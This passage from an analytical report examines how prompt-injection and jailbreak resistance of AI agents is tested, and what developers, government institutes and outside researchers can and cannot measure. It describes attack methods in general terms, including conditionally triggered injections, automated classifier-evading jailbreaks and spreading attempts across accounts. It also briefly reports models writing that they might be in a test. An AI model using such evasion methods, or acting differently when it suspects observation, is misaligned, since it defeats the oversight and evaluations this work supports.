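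Any two questions have four possible pairs of answers, which makes 144 pairs across all the questions. The nine test sets together do not cover 19 of these. Most of the gaps are between the rarer properties, where 15 of the 36 possible pairs are untested.

To test whether such gaps matter, Chang and colleagues had a model rewrite 40 attacks from AgentDojo. Each new version took effect only under a certain condition, stayed on the user's topic, and changed the content of the agent's actions rather than which actions it took. GPT-5.6 Luna resisted all 40 originals but failed on 7 of the new versions. With MELON, the defence that runs the model twice, it failed on 8. A filter that uses a language model to remove injected instructions reduced the failures to 3, and the agent still completed 90% of the users' tasks. CaMeL, which keeps planning separate from untrusted data, allowed one successful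 attack, but the agent completed 27.5% of the tasks.

The experiment shows that a model with a perfect score on a familiar set of attacks can fail when the same kinds of attack take a different form. It doesn't show which change made the attacks succeed, because the rewriting changed three properties at once and could also alter the user's request. With only 40 attacks, small differences between the defences could be due to chance.

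### Which cases become public

A case report proves that an attack was possible against a particular version of a product, but it doesn't show how common such attacks are. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four demonstrations published in about ten days in July 2026, but the number of published demonstrations doesn't measure how often attacks happen. One of the four didn't depend on misleading the model. The security company Manifold found that other browser extensions could imitate a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's email, because Claude's extension did not check that the click was real.

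Famous products receive much of this attention. When The Hacker News reported on Reprompt, it listed other recent findings, many of them about products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Cursor and Slack. Security companies have a reason to choose these targets, because a flaw in a product with millions of users attracts more publicity. An assistant that a firm built for its own staff could have the same flaws and never appear in such a list. The number of published flaws in a product therefore partly reflects how many researchers examined it.

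Counting CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, doesn't solve the problem. The Librarian, a much less famous assistant than ChatGPT, received four CVE numbers for a single group of flaws, while EchoLeak has one. ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, two serious attacks on ChatGPT, may have none, since Radware's accounts of them don't include any.

Attacks that somebody notices are also more likely to become public. The Instagram attackers posted images on famous accounts, and whoever attacked Cline published a package that anyone could inspect. A thief who used ShadowLeak before August 2025 would have left the victim with a normal-looking report and no record of the theft on her computer. The lack of known victims is therefore weak evidence that nobody used it, unless OpenAI kept its logs long enough and searched them for earlier attacks.

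## Who does the testing and what access they have

Only OpenAI could search those logs, and developers control much of the other evidence about their models as well. Published test results come from developers, government institutes, and outside researchers or firms, which differ in who makes the important decisions:

| | Developer | Government institute | Outside researcher or firm |
|---|---|---|---|
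| Who picks the attacks? | Its staff, automated attackers and hired testers | Its staff | The researcher |
| Who judges success? | The developer | The institute | The researcher |
| Who pays? | The developer | Taxpayers | A grant, a client or the firm itself |
| Who can withhold the result? | The developer | The institute, and the developer if the access agreement allows it | The researcher, or a client that requires secrecy |

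These groups overlap. Gray Swan ran its agent competition with several developers and both government institutes, and it also publishes its own comparison of models. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and keeps editorial control, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. In the comparison, the chance that indirect prompt injection would compromise a model across 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan published Nvidia's result as the worst, although it had developed other safety tests jointly with Nvidia.

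### Injection results from Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers report their own tests in a system card, which they publish with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent, without the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card, though Anthropic says it was more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. It also refused malicious requests from users at the lowest rate of the models compared, so a model can get better at resisting injection without getting better at refusing misuse.

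Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent with and without Auto Mode, a set of safeguards that scan incoming text for hidden instructions and block dangerous actions before the agent takes them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time without the safeguards and never in 129 scenarios with them. Up to 2.3% of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable, given the size of the sample. The 3.7% is probably a share of attempts, because no whole number of scenarios out of 129 gives that percentage.

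The browser test and the Gray Swan benchmark also rank Anthropic's models differently. Without safeguards, Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in the browser test, with a rate of 0.93%. But The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports rates of 5.9% for Sonnet 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark.

OpenAI runs some of its injection tests with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The company trained it through self-play after its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. Failure rates were higher when the attacks arrived through tools and outside content.

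On the Gray Swan benchmark, where both models faced the same attacks, Sol failed ten times as often as Opus 5 over 15 attempts. Sol's 0.05% and Opus 5's 2.0% therefore don't show that Sol is 40 times as secure. Even a single Gray Swan attempt succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time, about 60 times the rate in OpenAI's test. These figures can all be correct. OpenAI's figure is for direct attacks by a program that it also uses to make its models more robust, so Sol may have learned to resist that program's attacks in particular, whereas the Gray Swan attacks are indirect and were found by people.

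The two companies' own injection figures therefore can't be used to rank their models. The Gray Swan benchmark is a better basis, although Anthropic helped to develop it.

Second-hand figures can add to the confusion. ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a post by a German IT company, gives indirect injection failure rates of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 4.8% for Opus 5. The 4.8% matches neither the Gray Swan results nor the browser result for Opus 5. A buyer shouldn't use the comparison without details of the test behind it.

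OpenAI acknowledged in its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 that both of its prompt injection test sets came from the same data as its training examples, so they didn't measure resistance to new attacks. The technology site VentureBeat noted that the card also didn't separate results by type of agent or show how they changed over repeated attempts, whereas Anthropic had published rates for four types of agent.

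The same card illustrates a problem with developers judging their own tests. One version of GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor on another safety test. OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the failures to errors by its automated judge and the rest to real regressions. The check was reasonable, but a developer that looks for judge errors only after a bad result will correct the errors that lower its model's score and miss those that raise it.

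### Jailbreak results and the November releases

OpenAI reports that, on its own set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the replies that weren't refusals may have been useless to an attacker, and OpenAI's separate classifiers might have blocked others.

Jailbreak resistance can also get worse. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it changed which high-risk requests the new models refuse "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

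OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a large drop in one kind of data leakage, the recovery of the hidden reasoning behind a model's earlier answer. An adaptive automated attack succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Both the model and the safeguards changed, so the result doesn't show which made the difference.

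Anthropic's November release is one model sold with two levels of safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocked requests can't confirm this, because blocks would also fall if the classifiers missed more attacks.

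### What the government institutes found

In January 2025, the American institute now called CAISI published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, based on work with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The two institutes tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. They then developed new attacks on a sample of the office tasks, and the best of these attacks succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back.

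CAISI also repeated each attack 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, so about a fifth of the attacks failed every time. It added attacks with more serious consequences, such as making the agent run a malicious program or send targeted phishing emails, because trivial and disastrous actions count equally toward an average success rate.

Later in 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on the American models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

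CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test its models, because anyone can download and run them. It therefore tested them without any filters that DeepSeek may use in its own app. The models are now out of date. A government institute can also have an interest in the outcome, and the US Commerce Secretary presented this evaluation as evidence of American superiority.

Testing with a developer's cooperation can uncover flaws that outsiders would struggle to find. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a prompt injection. The attack worked about half the time. It let the attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate users on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. In a joint project on the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave AISI access that customers don't have, including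 to versions with some protections switched off. AISI reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities.

AISI measures jailbreak resistance partly by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, which is one method that works across a whole range of forbidden requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 compares two models released six months apart. The experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so the time they take to find is more informative than whether one exists. A beginner might need weeks, and someone who obtained the finished jailbreak would need no time.

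*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), also from AISI researchers, showed that a fully automated attack can get past the classifiers of leading developers. The attack's search triggered many flags, so developers are more likely to catch it by monitoring accounts over time than by judging each message separately.

Some institute tests don't measure safeguards. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the models tried to break into a simulated company network with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI says the results don't reflect how the public versions perform. They show how much damage a successful jailbreak could do, but not how hard jailbreaking the models would be.

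Developers' choice of outside testers also affects which risks get an independent check. Anthropic names two evaluation organisations, Frontier Design and METR, as testers of Opus 5.5 in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). thezvi describes outside tests of GPT-6.2's abilities in biology and hacking. OpenAI's own high-level biology tests found a slight decline since GPT-6 Astra, while the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements, which shows why a second tester is valuable. Buyers learn nothing about prompt injection from a statement that outsiders tested a model unless it specifies what they tested.

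### What outside testers can't do or see

Most outside researchers use an ordinary account. Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to bypass its safeguards through jailbreaks or prompt injection without authorisation, and OpenAI's terms prohibit users from circumventing safety measures. A tester who ignores these rules can lose her account mid-experiment, and she may break them again if she continues on a new one. Companies have good reasons for these bans, since a researcher's first messages can look the same as a criminal's.

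The risk of losing an account can also bias what researchers publish. Someone who depends on a company's models for other work may avoid testing them, or may test only open models, which nobody can stop them from using. Many results on monitors and jailbreaks come from small open models, only partly because researchers need access to internal activity.

Results from an ordinary account may not show how the product treats other customers, because OpenAI applies more cautious safeguards to accounts it assesses as higher risk. A researcher's first hundred attacks could raise her account's risk rating, and she would then be testing a stricter system than a new customer uses. Her overall success rate would be lower than a patient attacker could achieve by spreading the same attempts over several accounts.

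Testers sometimes get a response from a different model than the one they meant to test. Opus 4.8 responds to cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.2 blocks, and Opus 5 responds to blocked biology requests, according to Help Net Security. Suppose a tester sends 200 jailbreaks about cyberattacks, Fable's classifiers block 150, and Opus 4.8 refuses all of those. If 5 of the remaining 50 succeed, the success rate is 2.5% for the product and 10% for the attacks that reached Fable. A tester who didn't know which model had responded could report only the 2.5%, and might wrongly attribute it to Fable's training.

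Safeguards can also be invisible by design. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5, quoted in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion, described limits on help with building competing models and stated that they "will not be visible to the user". Under that design, a tester who got a poor answer would not have known whether the model lacked the ability or a safeguard had reduced it.

Models can change while their names stay the same. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) that one well-known jailbreak got GPT-4 to answer 78% of a set of harmful questions in March 2023 and 31% in June. Developers now often let programmers choose a dated version of a model, which makes a test easier to repeat. But the filters around the model and the standing instructions in a chat product can still change, so a second researcher who gets a different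 result may be testing a different system.

More access wouldn't solve every problem. Compared with other recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often wrote that they might be in a test, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Government testers and independent researchers have the same difficulty because they also have to invent their test situations. Only a service's operator can compare test results with live traffic.

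### Protection for good-faith testing

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and others, 2024) proposes two kinds of protection for researchers. In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension, which is necessary because a promise not to sue doesn't help a researcher whose account an automated system has closed. To stop criminals from claiming the same protection, the paper suggests that independent institutions such as universities could vet researchers, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

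In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard report for flaws that records the system and version, the steps to reproduce the flaw, and who could be harmed. They also wanted developers to run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and a shared centre to pass reports to every affected company. Without a shared channel, the participant in the Gray Swan competition whose attacks worked on nine models would have had to find and notify each developer.

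Companies have given outside researchers some access, mostly through programmes whose scope the companies control. Anthropic has paid invited researchers for universal jailbreaks, and in 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that got GPT-5 to answer ten biology questions. Participants in OpenAI's programme had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts and findings, so the public depends on OpenAI to learn whether anyone succeeded.

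In March 2026 OpenAI opened a wider programme for reporting safety flaws, including prompt injections that hijack an agent or leak a user's data. To qualify, an injection has to work at least half the time. The email that stole the contract in 3 of 50 runs would be far below that threshold, although a thief could keep sending it until it worked. The threshold spares OpenAI from investigating flukes, but it also makes the number of accepted reports a poor guide to attacks that work only occasionally.

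HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The safe harbour binds only those companies, so a researcher who tests an assistant built by one firm on another firm's model may need protection from both.

US law gives researchers partial protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but this doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the rules against bypassing technical locks, partly because it attributed researchers' difficulties to platforms' terms and account bans rather than those rules.

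### Legal powers to test

CAISI and AISI can test models before release only if developers consent. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to give any evaluators access.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when a company's documents aren't enough to show whether the company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover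 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 gives no such right to a university researcher or a firm that rents a model. But developers that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice are asked to give independent evaluators free access to the riskiest models after release, and not to take legal action against those who test in good faith. Article 92 and the code both cover access only to the model, so neither gives outsiders the user conversations they would need to count real attacks.
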